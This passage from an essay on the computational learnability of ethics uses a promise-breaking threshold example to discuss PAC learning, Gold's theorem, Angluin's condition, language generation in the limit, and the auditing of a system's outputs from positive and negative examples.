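Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies these results to moral learning and asks, for instance, how many labelled acts of courage a learner must see before it can recognise new ones. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", based on hardness results about planning, logic and strategy as well as learning. The learning results support this only weakly. They show that no efficient method succeeds on every member of certain classes, but nobody has shown that moral concepts require such a class. A PAC learner can also sometimes learn a concept perfectly. If any two concepts in a finite class differ on at least 1% of cases, a learner with an error below 1% has found exactly the right one, though there is still a risk δ that it fails to get its error that low.

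Stenseke locates the deeper problem in "justifying the moral assumptions" that make learning possible. The 20-feature example partly supports this, since assuming a conjunction reduces the requirement from millions of cases to 500. But the labels can test that assumption. The derivation of the bound uses it only to ensure that some conjunction will fit. If no conjunction fits the 500 labels, the assumption was false. If one does fit, it is probably right about at least 95% of cases from the same source, whether or not the target is really a conjunction. The labels cannot show whether the judges who supplied them are right, so relying on those judges still requires moral justification.

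Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, suggests that human values, even if stable, may be unlearnable because they are contradictory. It might be impossible to learn them from a feasible number of samples, or the learning problem might be NP-complete or harder. Yampolskiy does not prove this.

A proof that human values are unlearnable would first have to specify which value systems the learner might have to learn. No single concept is unlearnable in the PAC sense, because a learner whose class contains only that concept can return it without seeing any examples. To show that no practical number of examples would be enough, the proof would then have to establish that the class has infinite VC dimension, or that its VC dimension grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the case descriptions. Showing that values are complicated or varied would not be enough, since 500 labels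 can decide among 3.5 billion rules.

A proof that computing is the obstacle would have to show that every efficient learner fails, whatever form its answer takes, and that it fails on the kinds of cases people actually face. As Skalse notes, some classes of concepts are learnable when all cases are equally likely but not for every source of cases, so a proof about the worst possible source might have no bearing on human life.

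Contradictory labels do not establish either of these things. If judges call the same case wrong 60% of the time and fine 40% of the time, every rule will disagree with at least 40% of their labels. That limits how accurate any learner can be, but the best rule can still be learned from examples under the same condition on VC dimension. Contradictions can make the computation harder, though. Stenseke cites rules that add up weighted considerations and compare the total with a threshold. An efficient method finds such a rule when one fits all the labels, but finding the best one when none does is NP-hard.

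Yampolskiy also argues from the difficulty of ethical decisions, since in practice we can learn only functions that are feasible to compute. This difficulty may be a problem for learning moral truth, but it is much less of one for learning people's verdicts, which brains can evidently compute, often in seconds. Children also pick up much of their community's morality from limited experience, which suggests that the task is feasible for a learner with the right leanings. Neither point proves that a machine can learn these verdicts, because pseudorandom functions are also quick to compute but can't feasibly be learned from examples.

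No algorithm can decide, for every class, whether it is learnable. Caro (2021) proves this in *Undecidability of Learnability* with a construction based on whether a computer program ever halts. A similar construction builds a class from a formal system of mathematics. The concepts in this class can differ only at numbers that encode a contradiction, meaning a pair of theorems, one the negation of the other. If the system is consistent, there are no such numbers, so the class contains a single concept and is trivially learnable. If the system is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so there are infinitely many such numbers and the VC dimension is infinite. The class is therefore learnable exactly when the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this class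 is learnable either.

These theorems rule out a universal test for learnability, but the question is still easy to settle for many particular classes, such as the conjunctions and the promise thresholds. The theorems would apply to human values only if someone described a class of value systems whose learnability depended on an undecidable question, as it does for the classes Caro built for that purpose.

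## Can a learner ever settle on exactly the right concept?

PAC learning allows a learner to go on misjudging a small share of cases forever. Identification in the limit, the standard in Gold's 1967 model, requires the learner to stop making mistakes eventually, however long that takes. Gold had in mind children learning a first language. As Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) point out in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, children hear many valid sentences, but adults rarely correct them when they say invalid ones.

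In the model, a teacher picks a concept from a class that the learner knows and presents an endless list of positive examples. The list can be in any order and can repeat cases, but it must include every case to which the concept applies. After each case the learner guesses a concept from the class, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner *identifies* the class if, for every concept in the class and every list the teacher could present for that concept, its guesses eventually become right and stay right.

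### Gold's impossibility result

Gold proved that no learner can identify certain classes in this way, and the promise with an unknown threshold is one of them. If we number the cases by the harm averted, the wrong ones are either 0 to n − 1, for some threshold n, or all the numbers ("always wrong"). Suppose the teacher shows only wrong cases and some learner identifies the class. The teacher can then build the following list.

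1. Show 0 again and again. The only wrong case under threshold 1 is 0, so this is a complete list for threshold 1, and the learner must at some point guess threshold 1.
2. Once it does, show 1 again and again. The list now contains 0 and 1, the wrong cases under threshold 2, so the learner must at some point guess threshold 2.
3. Then show 2 until the learner guesses threshold 3, and continue in the same way through all the numbers.

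If the learner at some stage never makes the required guess, the teacher repeats the same case forever. The list is then complete for one of the thresholds, and the learner has failed to identify it. If the learner makes the required guess at every stage, the list ends up containing every number, so it is a complete list for "always wrong". But the learner has guessed a threshold infinitely many times, so it never settled on "always wrong". Either way the learner fails, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies the class.

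*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the general form of this proof. It applies to any class that contains an endless chain of concepts, each including everything in the one before and something more, along with the concept that combines them all. Because a learner is a fixed rule, there is a list of examples from which it will fail to settle on the right concept, even if the teacher doesn't know the rule and no one ever finds the list.

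Different learners fail on different targets. A learner that always guesses the lowest threshold that fits, which is one more than the largest number seen, eventually settles on the right threshold if there is one. But if breaking a promise is always wrong, it keeps raising its guess forever. A learner that switches to "always wrong" after seeing 1,000 different wrong cases is correct when breaking a promise is always wrong, but it is mistaken about every threshold from 1,000 up.

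The problem comes from combining the thresholds with "always wrong". The first of these learners would identify the thresholds alone, and if the class contained only "always wrong", there would be nothing to learn. Charikar and colleagues prove that a learner allowed k guesses at a time can identify a class if and only if the class splits into k parts that a learner with one guess could identify. Two guesses are therefore enough for the promise, with one being "always wrong" and the other the lowest threshold that fits. One of them will eventually be right and stay right, but the learner will never find out which. This problem doesn't arise in PAC learning, where combining two learnable classes always gives another learnable class.

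### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of concepts a learner can identify from positive examples. Each concept in the class must have a *tell-tale set*, a finite set of its positive examples that no smaller concept in the class also contains. One concept is smaller than another if the other includes all of its cases and more.

For threshold 41, the single case 40 is a tell-tale set. Any candidate that counts 40 as wrong also counts 0 to 39 as wrong, so it cannot be smaller than threshold 41. "Always wrong" has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of wrong cases has a largest member m, and threshold m + 1 covers the whole set while leaving out every number above m.

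Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, explain why the condition is necessary. If a learner can identify a concept, some finite list of its cases must lead the learner to guess it and stick with that guess whatever further cases of it appear. Otherwise a teacher could alternate between showing the next case of the concept and showing cases that change the learner's guess. The resulting list would include every case, yet the learner would never settle on the concept. The cases in the finite list form a tell-tale set. If a smaller concept within the first contained them all, the teacher could start a list for the smaller concept with that finite list. The learner would then keep guessing the larger concept, because every later case would belong to it too, and would never identify the smaller one.

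The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the learner puts the candidates in a fixed order and, after each example, guesses the first one that covers everything seen so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. The right concept meets both requirements once its own tell-tale set has appeared. If an earlier candidate leaves out some case of the right concept, that case will eventually appear and eliminate it. If an earlier candidate covers all of those cases and more, part of its tell-tale set lies outside the right concept and will never appear, so the learner never guesses it. The learner therefore reaches the right concept eventually and keeps guessing it.

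A learner that is a computer program also needs a way to find the tell-tale sets. Lange and colleagues note that a procedure that lists the members of each set is enough, even if it never indicates that a set is complete. The learner checks the members listed so far.

Gold's theorem remains relevant to ethics even though there is presumably a limit to the harm that breaking a promise could avert. A limit leaves finitely many candidates, and any class with finitely many candidates meets Angluin's condition. If the limit is one million, "always wrong" has a tell-tale set, namely the case numbered one million. But to settle on "always wrong", the learner would need an example in which a promise is broken to avert the worst harm possible and a teacher still calls it wrong, and few people will ever be given one.

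### Learning from permitted cases

A learner can identify the same class if the teacher shows only permitted breaches. The teacher must be allowed to pause and show nothing, because "always wrong" has no permitted cases. The learner guesses "always wrong" until a permitted breach appears. From then on it guesses that the threshold is the smallest number it has seen.

If breaking a promise is always wrong, this learner is right from the start. If the threshold is 41, a permitted breach that averts harm of 41 must eventually appear, and none that averts less ever will, so the learner guesses 41 from that point on. If the first permitted breach averts harm of 60, the learner can change its guess at most 59 more times, because each new guess is lower than the last and the lowest possible threshold is 1.

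The tell-tale sets explain the difference.

| Rule | Wrong cases | Tell-tale set | Permitted cases | Tell-tale set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 41 | 0 to 40 | 40 | 41 and above | 41 |
| Always wrong | all | none exists | none | the empty set |

A learner that sees only positive examples can't recover from a guess that is too broad, because every later example will fit it. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, call this overgeneralization. A learner shown only wrong cases has to guess "always wrong" at some point, in case it is true, and if there is a threshold, no wrong case will ever refute that guess. A learner shown only permitted cases can start with the rule that permits nothing and permit more only when an example requires it. This learner eventually finds exactly where the exceptions to a moral rule begin, while the one shown only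 wrong cases may never learn whether there are any. A teacher who labels both kinds of case avoids the problem, since Gold proved that a learner can identify any class from fully labelled lists as long as its candidates can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

A learner that sees only permitted cases usually cannot tell when it has finished. After seeing 60, 45 and 41, it guesses 41, but 40 might still appear. It can be certain only if 1 appears. Nor can anyone say in advance how many examples it will need, even for very small classes. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two candidates, the set of all strings of symbols and the set of strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears, and it will eventually be right, but the teacher can show any number of even-length strings first.

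A single mistake by the teacher can also prevent a learner from settling on the right concept. Suppose a list contains 40 once and then every number from 41 up. It could be a perfect list for threshold 40 or a list for threshold 41 with one mistake, and a learner that has to allow for one mistake cannot tell which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another class that a learner can identify from perfect lists but not from lists with one wrong example. In the PAC setting, random mistakes only raised the number of labelled cases needed.

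### Misreadings of the theorem

No single language is unlearnable in Gold's sense, just as no single concept is unlearnable in the PAC sense. The proof of Gold's theorem depends only on how the candidate languages relate to each other. Many cognitive scientists took the theorem to bear on whether children are born with knowledge of language, and Johnson shows that several of them misunderstood it. Some thought it implies that complicated languages are unlearnable. Terrence Deacon attributed the difficulty to the layered structure of sentences, and Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote that relative clauses may make a language unlearnable.

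A single example is enough to identify the right concept among infinitely many candidates if no two of them share a case. So the number of candidates is not the obstacle either, although Jesse Prinz suggested that it was. To use Gold's theorem to argue that human values can't be learned, a critic would have to show that the candidate value systems are nested roughly as the promise rules are, and that the learner sees only one kind of example.

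Other readers thought the theorem concerns an unrealistic learner. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff objected that "Gold's learner was an unbiased learner", and Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every possible grammar. Johnson replies that the proof covers every learner, including those with preferences, strategies and limited memories. A learner may consider threshold 41 a thousand times more plausible than any other and still fail on the teacher's list. Removing some of the candidates from this class can help, but ranking them does not.

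Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff also complained that Gold's learner receives bare sentences without context. Johnson answers that an example can contain as much information as we like, including its context and meaning. The moral equivalent would be a teacher who gives reasons. I think Johnson is right that the theorem can still apply when examples are richer, but richer examples can change the class of concepts the learner has to choose from. If the teacher explains every wrongly broken promise by saying "you gave your word", the reason fits all the candidate concepts and the proof still holds. But if the teacher says "the harm you prevented was too small to excuse it", the learner can immediately rule out the concept on which breaking a promise is always wrong.

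### Silence as evidence

Prinz proposed that learners could make up for the lack of correction by noticing what they do not hear. If a child expects a certain kind of sentence and it never comes, the child can conclude that it is not part of the language. A learner of the promise rule could similarly guess "always wrong" as long as new record harms keep appearing, and switch to the lowest threshold that fits whenever 1,000 examples pass without a new record. If there is a threshold, the records eventually stop and the learner settles on it. If breaking a promise is always wrong, the learner succeeds on any list where new records keep coming at least once every 1,000 examples. But if a list repeats old cases 1,000 times between records, the learner will keep switching back to a threshold.

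The theorem therefore depends on requiring the learner to succeed on every possible list. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that choosing examples at random is not enough on its own to remove the difficulty. In their setting, examples are drawn independently from an unknown source that gives every positive case some chance of appearing. If the class meets Angluin's condition, there is a learner whose chance of guessing wrongly falls almost exponentially as examples accumulate. If it does not, then for every learner there is a source on which its chance of guessing wrongly does not shrink to zero.

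The absence of certain examples becomes good evidence if the learner knows something about how the examples are produced. Suppose it knows that, if breaking a promise is always wrong, then in one example in a hundred breaking the promise will avert harm above 50. The chance of seeing no such example in 1,000 is then 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so their absence is strong evidence for a threshold. If the learner knows the frequencies of all the cases, it can repeat the test at higher and higher levels of harm as the list of examples grows, and it will settle on the right rule with probability 1. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi report a more general result for language, that a learner can recover the exact model behind a wide class of languages from samples alone.

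Gold found another exception. If a simple kind of program, called primitive recursive, generates the teacher's list, the learner can try such programs in order and always guess the first one whose output matches the list so far. The learner eventually settles on a program that prints exactly the right cases. This is of limited use because the learner may have no way to tell whether its program will ever print a given case. Johnson doubts that the result has any interesting psychological meaning.

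Johnson mainly objects that identification differs from what children do when they acquire a language. A normal child in normal surroundings acquires the language, or something close enough to it, within a few years, after hearing about 4,280,000 sentences by one estimate Johnson cites. Identification has no time limit, but the learner must get the language exactly right, even from lists that no child would ever hear. Neither kind of learnability implies the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but doesn't affect the calculators people use.

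This reply works well for children learning to speak, but it is less reassuring about promises. The list that defeats the learner includes many low-stakes breaches before each one with slightly higher stakes. Ordinary life is similar, since people break many promises about dinners and deadlines but very few to save a life. A learner could therefore handle every ordinary case correctly and easily remain unsure whether the rule against breaking promises has exceptions when the stakes are very high.

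### Exact and approximate success

The PAC learner that needed only 59 labelled cases for the promise rule is the same learner that guesses the lowest threshold that fits, and it never uses the permitted cases. If breaking a promise is always wrong, every concept it guesses is false, because each one sets a threshold above which breaking a promise is permitted. It will still very probably be nearly right after 59 cases, and it will get steadily closer as fewer of the cases it meets lie above its threshold.

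A class can also be identifiable without being PAC learnable. One example is the class of all finite sets of acts, which suits someone who thinks that wrong acts form a finite list with no pattern. A learner can identify this class by guessing that the wrong acts are exactly those it has seen so far, because the teacher must eventually show them all. But the class includes every possible labelling of any finite set of cases, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. The learner only memorises the list, so it will call some wrong acts fine until it has seen them all.

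Whether approximate success is enough depends on what the learner is for. Someone deciding whether to miss a dinner does not need to know if a promise would still bind with a million lives at stake, but an auditor might. Suppose a machine condemns every broken promise, and an auditor who has seen only wrong breaches must decide whether the machine ever condemns a permissible one. The answer is no if breaking a promise is always wrong, and yes if there is any threshold above which it becomes permissible. The auditor therefore has to determine whether a threshold exists, which Gold's theorem shows is impossible from wrong breaches alone. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. A detector that sees only positive examples can eventually tell whether a system's outputs all fall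 under the target concept exactly when some learner can identify the class of concepts from which the target is drawn.

A learner that has to produce a definition can face a further difficulty, even when it sees both positive and negative examples. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1990), in *Logic and Learning*, imagine objects in an endless row, with a concept that applies to just one of them. That object might have exactly two others before it, or exactly three, and so on. Or a second endless row might follow the first, and the concept might apply only to the first object in the second row. The learner finds out, one fact at a time, which objects come before which and whether the concept applies to them. Each possibility has a correct definition, but any finite collection of facts about the double row also fits a single row in which the object stands far enough along, so no learner can settle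 on the correct definition in every case.

An agent can act without knowing a concept's definition or exact boundary if it can find enough cases that certainly fall under the concept. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner that only has to produce new positive examples can eventually do so without error for any list of candidate concepts, provided that each candidate covers infinitely many cases.

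## Can an agent act permissibly without knowing the exact boundary?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's teacher but change the learner's task. After each example, the learner produces a case the teacher has not yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether that case falls under the concept. The learner achieves "generation in the limit" if, from some point on, every case it produces falls under the concept. Their method achieves this for every countable class (one whose candidates can be put in a numbered list), as long as each candidate covers infinitely many cases. That includes many classes that no learner can identify.

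### The critical candidates

Suppose the list has three candidates, in this order: all whole numbers from 1 up, the even numbers, and the multiples of 4. The target is the even numbers. A learner that works down the list, using each candidate until an example refutes it, will never reach the target. No even number can refute the first candidate, so the learner may go on producing odd numbers forever.

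Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner looks for *critical* candidates instead. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. The learner takes the last critical candidate and produces the lowest new number from it.

| Examples so far | Candidates that fit | Last critical candidate | Learner produces |
|---|---|---|---|
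| 4, 8 | all three | multiples of 4 | 12 |
| 4, 8, 6 | all numbers, even numbers | even numbers | 2 |

After seeing 4 and 8, the learner wrongly hypothesizes that the set is the multiples of 4, but its output is still valid because every multiple of 4 is even. The number 6 then rules out that hypothesis, and the learner switches to the even numbers without ever having produced an invalid output.

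With an infinite list the learner cannot inspect every candidate, so after t examples it considers only the first t. (On the short list, this would cause one mistake, because after the single example 4 the learner would consider only "all numbers" and produce 1.) To see why the method works, suppose the target is number 50 on the list. If any of the 49 earlier candidates leaves out a case that belongs to the target, the teacher must eventually show that case, which eliminates the candidate. After finitely many examples, the only earlier candidates left contain the whole target, and from then on the target is critical. Any critical candidate further down the list lies inside the target. Once the learner has also reached number 50, its last critical candidate is therefore the target or part of it, and everything it produces is valid.

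The learner never finds out that it has reached this stage. It may also make many mistakes first, because in some classes no new case is ever certain to be valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which each concept is an evenly spaced sequence, such as 100, 105, 110 and so on, plus any finite set of extra numbers. Every number the learner has seen might be an extra. It can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and adding their difference to the larger one. If the extras are 3 and 17 and the teacher shows them first, the learner produces 31, which is wrong. Once the two largest numbers are 100 and 110, it produces 120 and makes no more mistakes. A moral code with a general permission and a finite number of one-off dispensations would have the same structure. An agent using this method would sometimes generalise from a dispensation and do wrong, and it could never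 be sure that it had stopped making such mistakes.

### Breaking promises without knowing the threshold

In the promise example, the agent can avoid mistakes. Call the amount of harm a breach averts its *stakes*, and suppose that breaking a promise is permitted at stakes n or higher. (This excludes the rule "always wrong", which permits no breach that the agent could produce.) A teacher shows the agent one permitted breach, at stakes 7. The threshold n must then be a whole number from 1 to 7, and all seven candidates permit breaches at 7 and above. So the agent can safely break promises at stakes of 7 or more without knowing n.

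If n is 4, the agent will mistakenly keep its promise at stakes 4, 5 and 6, where it could permissibly break it. If the teacher later shows a permitted breach at 5, the agent will make this mistake only at 4. One example is enough to keep it from ever breaking a promise impermissibly, even though no fixed number of examples is enough for it to know n. This depends on the assumption, built into the class, that averting more harm never makes an excuse worse.

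### Validity and breadth

Two aims conflict here, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call *validity* (producing only cases that fall under the concept) and *breadth* (producing the full range of them). Their own method can sacrifice nearly all breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) explain in *Density Measures for Language Generation* that the learner keeps moving to narrower candidates because it is never sure that it has gone far enough, so its outputs can shrink to a vanishing share of the target.

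A learner achieves full breadth if, after finitely many examples, it can produce every valid case the teacher has not shown, and nothing else. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, prove that this is possible exactly when the class is identifiable. It is therefore possible for the promise thresholds, since a learner shown permitted breaches eventually settles on n.

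Full breadth becomes impossible if we let the stakes go below zero without limit and add the candidate "breaking a promise is always permitted". Negative stakes mean that the breach does more harm than it averts. A cautious agent breaks promises only at stakes at least as high as the lowest it has seen permitted, so it never does wrong. But if breaking a promise is always permitted, the agent still holds back from infinitely many permissible breaches after any number of examples. A bolder agent could at some point start breaking promises at any stakes, but it would do wrong if there is a threshold. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that no method avoids both failures for this class, even if the learner may produce a finite number of invalid outputs.

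Breadth is easier to achieve if the learner may miss finitely many permitted acts. Suppose all possible acts are numbered and at most one is forbidden. No learner can identify this class of possible rules from permitted acts, because no finite set of them establishes that nothing is forbidden. But an agent can treat every act as permitted except the lowest-numbered one it has not yet seen. If act 5 is forbidden, the teacher eventually shows acts 1 to 4, and from then on the agent avoids only act 5. If nothing is forbidden, the agent always avoids one permitted act, but the act it avoids keeps changing. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this change is unavoidable, because a learner that must settle on a fixed range of outputs can limit its omissions to finitely many acts only for identifiable classes. The same restriction applies to a learner that must miss nothing.

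Kleinberg and Wei measure breadth by putting the target's cases in a fixed order and calculating what fraction of the first N the learner ever produces, as N grows. In 2025 they proved that a learner can always keep this fraction above some positive constant while eventually producing only valid cases, and they later raised the guarantee to one half. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because the teacher and the learner take turns. Even if the learner knew the target, the teacher could present about half of the cases before the learner produced them.

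A learner can cover a good share of cases overall and still leave large gaps. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some classes, every learner that becomes valid must leave arbitrarily long stretches of the ordered cases almost untouched. An agent like this might use half of its permissions overall and still avoid nearly every permissible way of, say, criticising a friend. If cases vary along two or more dimensions, there may also be no single best learner. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei construct classes in which covering one possible target well requires covering another less well. A designer who is unsure which of two moral codes is correct might therefore have to choose in advance which code the agent will make fuller use of.

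These limits all apply to learners that see only positive examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that learners also given examples of what falls outside the concept can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable class.

### How many examples, and how many mistakes

For an infinite class, there may be no fixed number of examples that makes the learner safe for every target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that there is such a number for a finite class, which depends on how the candidates overlap. Suppose that two candidates have exactly m cases in common. If the teacher shows all m, every new case is invalid under at least one of the two. But if the sample is larger than the largest finite overlap in the class, the candidates that still fit must share infinitely many cases, and the learner can safely choose from those.

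Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, show that finite overlaps can be very large even when the candidates are simple. One of their constructions can be written as a pair of rules for a ceremony with ten gestures, numbered 1 to 10. Under one rule, a correct performance includes every even-numbered gesture at least once and no odd-numbered gesture more than once. The other rule swaps odd and even. Each rule allows infinitely many performances, but only the 10! = 3,628,800 performances that contain each gesture exactly once satisfy both. Even if a teacher demonstrated all of these, the learner would not know another performance that is sure to be correct.

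The ceremony rules belong to a family of languages for which the required number of examples grows exponentially with the size of the descriptions. The required number is much larger for regular languages, which are the patterns a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Arenas and colleagues construct a class of just eight regular languages for which 10⁷⁷ examples are not enough.

For context-free languages, whose grammars allow phrases nested inside phrases to any depth, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples, even when there are only two candidates. The proof turns any computer program into two grammars. If the program halts after t steps, the grammars have exactly 2^t strings in common. A sufficient number of examples would therefore limit how long the program could run before halting. Anyone who could compute that number could work out whether any program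 halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

These are worst cases, and Arenas and colleagues note that generation may still be practical if the finite overlaps that learners meet are small. One example was enough for promises because all the thresholds that fit a permitted breach permit infinitely many of the same breaches. The barrier would matter for ethics if plausible moral codes agreed on a huge but finite set of permissible acts and no others. That would be a strange pattern of disagreement, though two short rules can produce it, as in the ceremony example.

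The number of examples needed for safety can also greatly exceed the number of mistakes. In the ceremony, a learner can keep performing each gesture once until the teacher has used all 3,628,800 orders. It then has to guess, but the teacher's next new example reveals which rule is correct, so the learner makes at most one mistake. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) proves that for any class of N candidates, a learner can limit itself to log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, which is nine mistakes for 1,000 candidates.

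The method gives every candidate a weight of 1. The learner always produces the new case with the most total weight behind it. After the teacher gives the next example, the learner drops the candidates that the example refutes and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that excludes the learner's last output. The total weight never rises. The learner's output had at least as much weight behind it as the teacher's example did, so the doubling adds no more weight than was dropped. But each mistake doubles the target's weight. After k mistakes the target weighs 2^k, which can't exceed the starting total of N.

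For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues get a limit on mistakes that grows with the logarithm of the target's position on the list. A learner that achieves this limit must give up Charikar and Pabbaraju's guarantees about how soon the last mistake comes. Either way, every mistake counts the same. Nine wrong acts may be tolerable if they are all minor discourtesies, but not if one of them kills someone.

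### When the agent cannot choose its case

In all of these results, the learner chooses which case to produce. Someone planning a free afternoon has a similar choice and can stick to activities that are clearly fine. A doctor whose patient asks for a prognosis has to answer or decline, and can't avoid that decision by doing something permissible elsewhere.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly cover this with a version of the model in which the learner also receives a prompt, the beginning of a string, and must complete it validly. The prompt can stand for a situation and the completion for a response. A learner still eventually succeeds on any countable class if every candidate allows infinitely many valid completions of every prompt. But even with only two candidates, no fixed number of examples guarantees valid completions any longer. Suppose both candidates accept every string that begins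 with *a*, but one accepts strings beginning with *b* only if their length is odd, and the other only if it is even. The teacher can show any number of strings that begin with *a* and then give *b* as the prompt, and the learner will have no way to tell which length is valid. In the same way, a person may have seen thousands of examples of good conduct at work and have no basis for deciding what to do when a friend asks for an alibi.

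The requirement of unlimited valid completions also fits many moral choices poorly. For example, an agent that has made a promise can often only keep it or break it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan weaken the requirement to at least one valid completion that the teacher has not yet shown, by giving the learner extra computing power. The learner may still give many wrong answers before it succeeds.

Inaction can also be wrong. The agent that had seen one permitted breach at stakes 7 was safe because keeping a promise was always allowed. Suppose instead that morality requires people to break a promise at stakes n or higher, as it plausibly does when a life is at risk. If n is 4, the agent does wrong by keeping a promise at stakes 4, 5 or 6. But it can't safely break promises at those stakes either, because for all it knows n is 7. When every case has exactly one right response, always responding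 correctly amounts to finding the boundary. A teacher can eventually make this possible by demonstrating the required response at many different stakes, but the agent may have to act at stakes 5 before anyone has shown it what to do there.

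## How much do examples of wrongdoing help?

The results on generation assume a teacher who shows only permissible acts. Parents, courts and companies also point out wrong acts, which are negative examples for a learner of the concept *permitted*. Gold also studied teaching with negative examples, in which the teacher eventually presents every possible case, in any order, and labels each one correctly.

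### Learning from a complete list

A learner can use such a list to identify the right concept in any class whose candidates it can number. It always guesses the lowest-numbered candidate that agrees with every label so far. Suppose the right concept is number 50. Each of the 49 earlier candidates disagrees with it about at least one case, and the teacher must eventually present that case with a label that rules the candidate out. All 49 are therefore ruled out after finitely many examples. No correct label can rule out number 50, so the learner guesses it from then on.

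In the promise example, the learner can list "always wrong" first, then threshold 1, threshold 2 and so on. If breaking a promise is always wrong, the learner is right from the start. If the threshold is 41, the learner guesses "always wrong" until it sees a permitted breach, then guesses the lowest threshold that fits the examples so far. Its guess is correct and stays correct once it has seen both a permitted breach and a wrong breach at 40.

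With complete labels, the teacher in Gold's proof can no longer defeat every learner by repeating examples of wrongdoing. The teacher must also show the breach at the threshold and label it permitted, which rules out the hypothesis that a breach is always wrong. The 1996 thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* notes that Gold proved the regular and the context-free languages learnable from complete labels, and that no learner can identify either class from positive examples alone.

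The list can also be random. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for every countable class, a learner's chance of guessing wrongly can fall exponentially as examples accumulate, provided the examples come independently from a source that gives every case some chance of appearing. The rate depends on how often the deciding cases appear. Suppose the threshold is 41 and the source produces breaches at 40 and at 41 once in a thousand examples each. After 10,000 examples, the chance that the learner has missed at least one of them is below one in 11,000. If the source produces each only once in a million examples, the learner has almost certainly missed both.

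Some classes need far less than a complete list. In the version of the promise example where stakes can go below zero without limit, one possible rule is that breaking a promise is always permitted. No learner can identify this class of rules from permitted breaches alone, because it can never rule out "always permitted". A single wrong breach is enough to rule it out. The learner guesses "always permitted" until the teacher marks a breach as wrong, and from then on it guesses the lowest stakes at which it has seen a permitted breach. If it has seen a permitted breach at 7 and a wrong one at −2, only nine thresholds remain, and further permitted breaches will eventually show which is right.

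Other classes can be learned only if the learner is given every negative example. If the wrong acts form a finite list with no pattern and a teacher leaves one out, the learner cannot discover it. That act never appears among the permitted acts the learner sees, but at any time infinitely many permitted acts have not appeared either.

### Auditing a system's outputs

Negative examples also make it easier to audit another system. Karbasi and colleagues proved that auditing a system from positive examples alone is as hard as identification. In their set-up, the auditor can ask whether the system would produce any given case. They are concerned with false statements by language models, but the set-up applies equally well to a system that should propose only permissible acts.

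Identification is enough for auditing because the auditor can run the identifying learner, take its current guess, and check a growing list of cases for any that the system would produce but the guess excludes. Once the guess is permanently correct, the auditor's verdict soon becomes permanently correct too.

Conversely, an auditor that always succeeds from positive examples can be used to build a learner. The learner treats each candidate concept as if it were a system and runs the auditor on it to check whether it strays outside the target. A candidate that leaves out part of the target eventually conflicts with an example. One that includes the whole target and more never does, but the auditor eventually reports that it strays. The learner guesses the first candidate that fits the examples and passes the audit, and its guesses eventually settle on the target.

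With a complete labelled list, the auditor succeeds for every countable class without needing to learn anything. It checks whether the system would produce each case that the teacher marks as outside the concept, and raises an alarm only if it would. Because the list is complete, the auditor will eventually find a violation if there is one. An alarm is therefore conclusive, but the auditor can never certify that the system has no violations.

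Earlier, the auditor had seen only examples of promises that were wrong to break, and so could not tell whether a machine that condemns every broken promise ever condemns a permissible one. With one example of a promise that was permissible to break, the auditor can tell that it does.

This method requires every negative label to be correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some are mistaken, but for some classes a single mistake is enough to make the auditor fail. Suppose the teacher may have made one mistake, each case appears once, and exactly one of the system's outputs is marked wrong. If the class contains two concepts that differ only in whether they permit that output, both fit the list, and the auditor can't tell which is right without a second, independent opinion on the same output.

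### Avoiding a set of harmful cases

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that gets a more realistic kind of negative example. The teacher presents cases from a target set K and a harmful set H, says which set each case comes from, and eventually shows every member of both. K might contain answers that are useful to a chatbot user, and H answers that help someone do harm. Some answers belong to both. The learner has to stay within the cases that are in K but not in H.

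The labels can fall short of the complete list that makes identification easy, because some cases may lie in neither set, and the teacher never shows those. Suppose K is the set of permitted breaches in the version with unlimited negative stakes, and H contains only acts of torture, which every candidate already excludes. The wrong breaches are then in neither set, so the learner gets plenty of negative examples, but none of them helps it find out which promises it may break.

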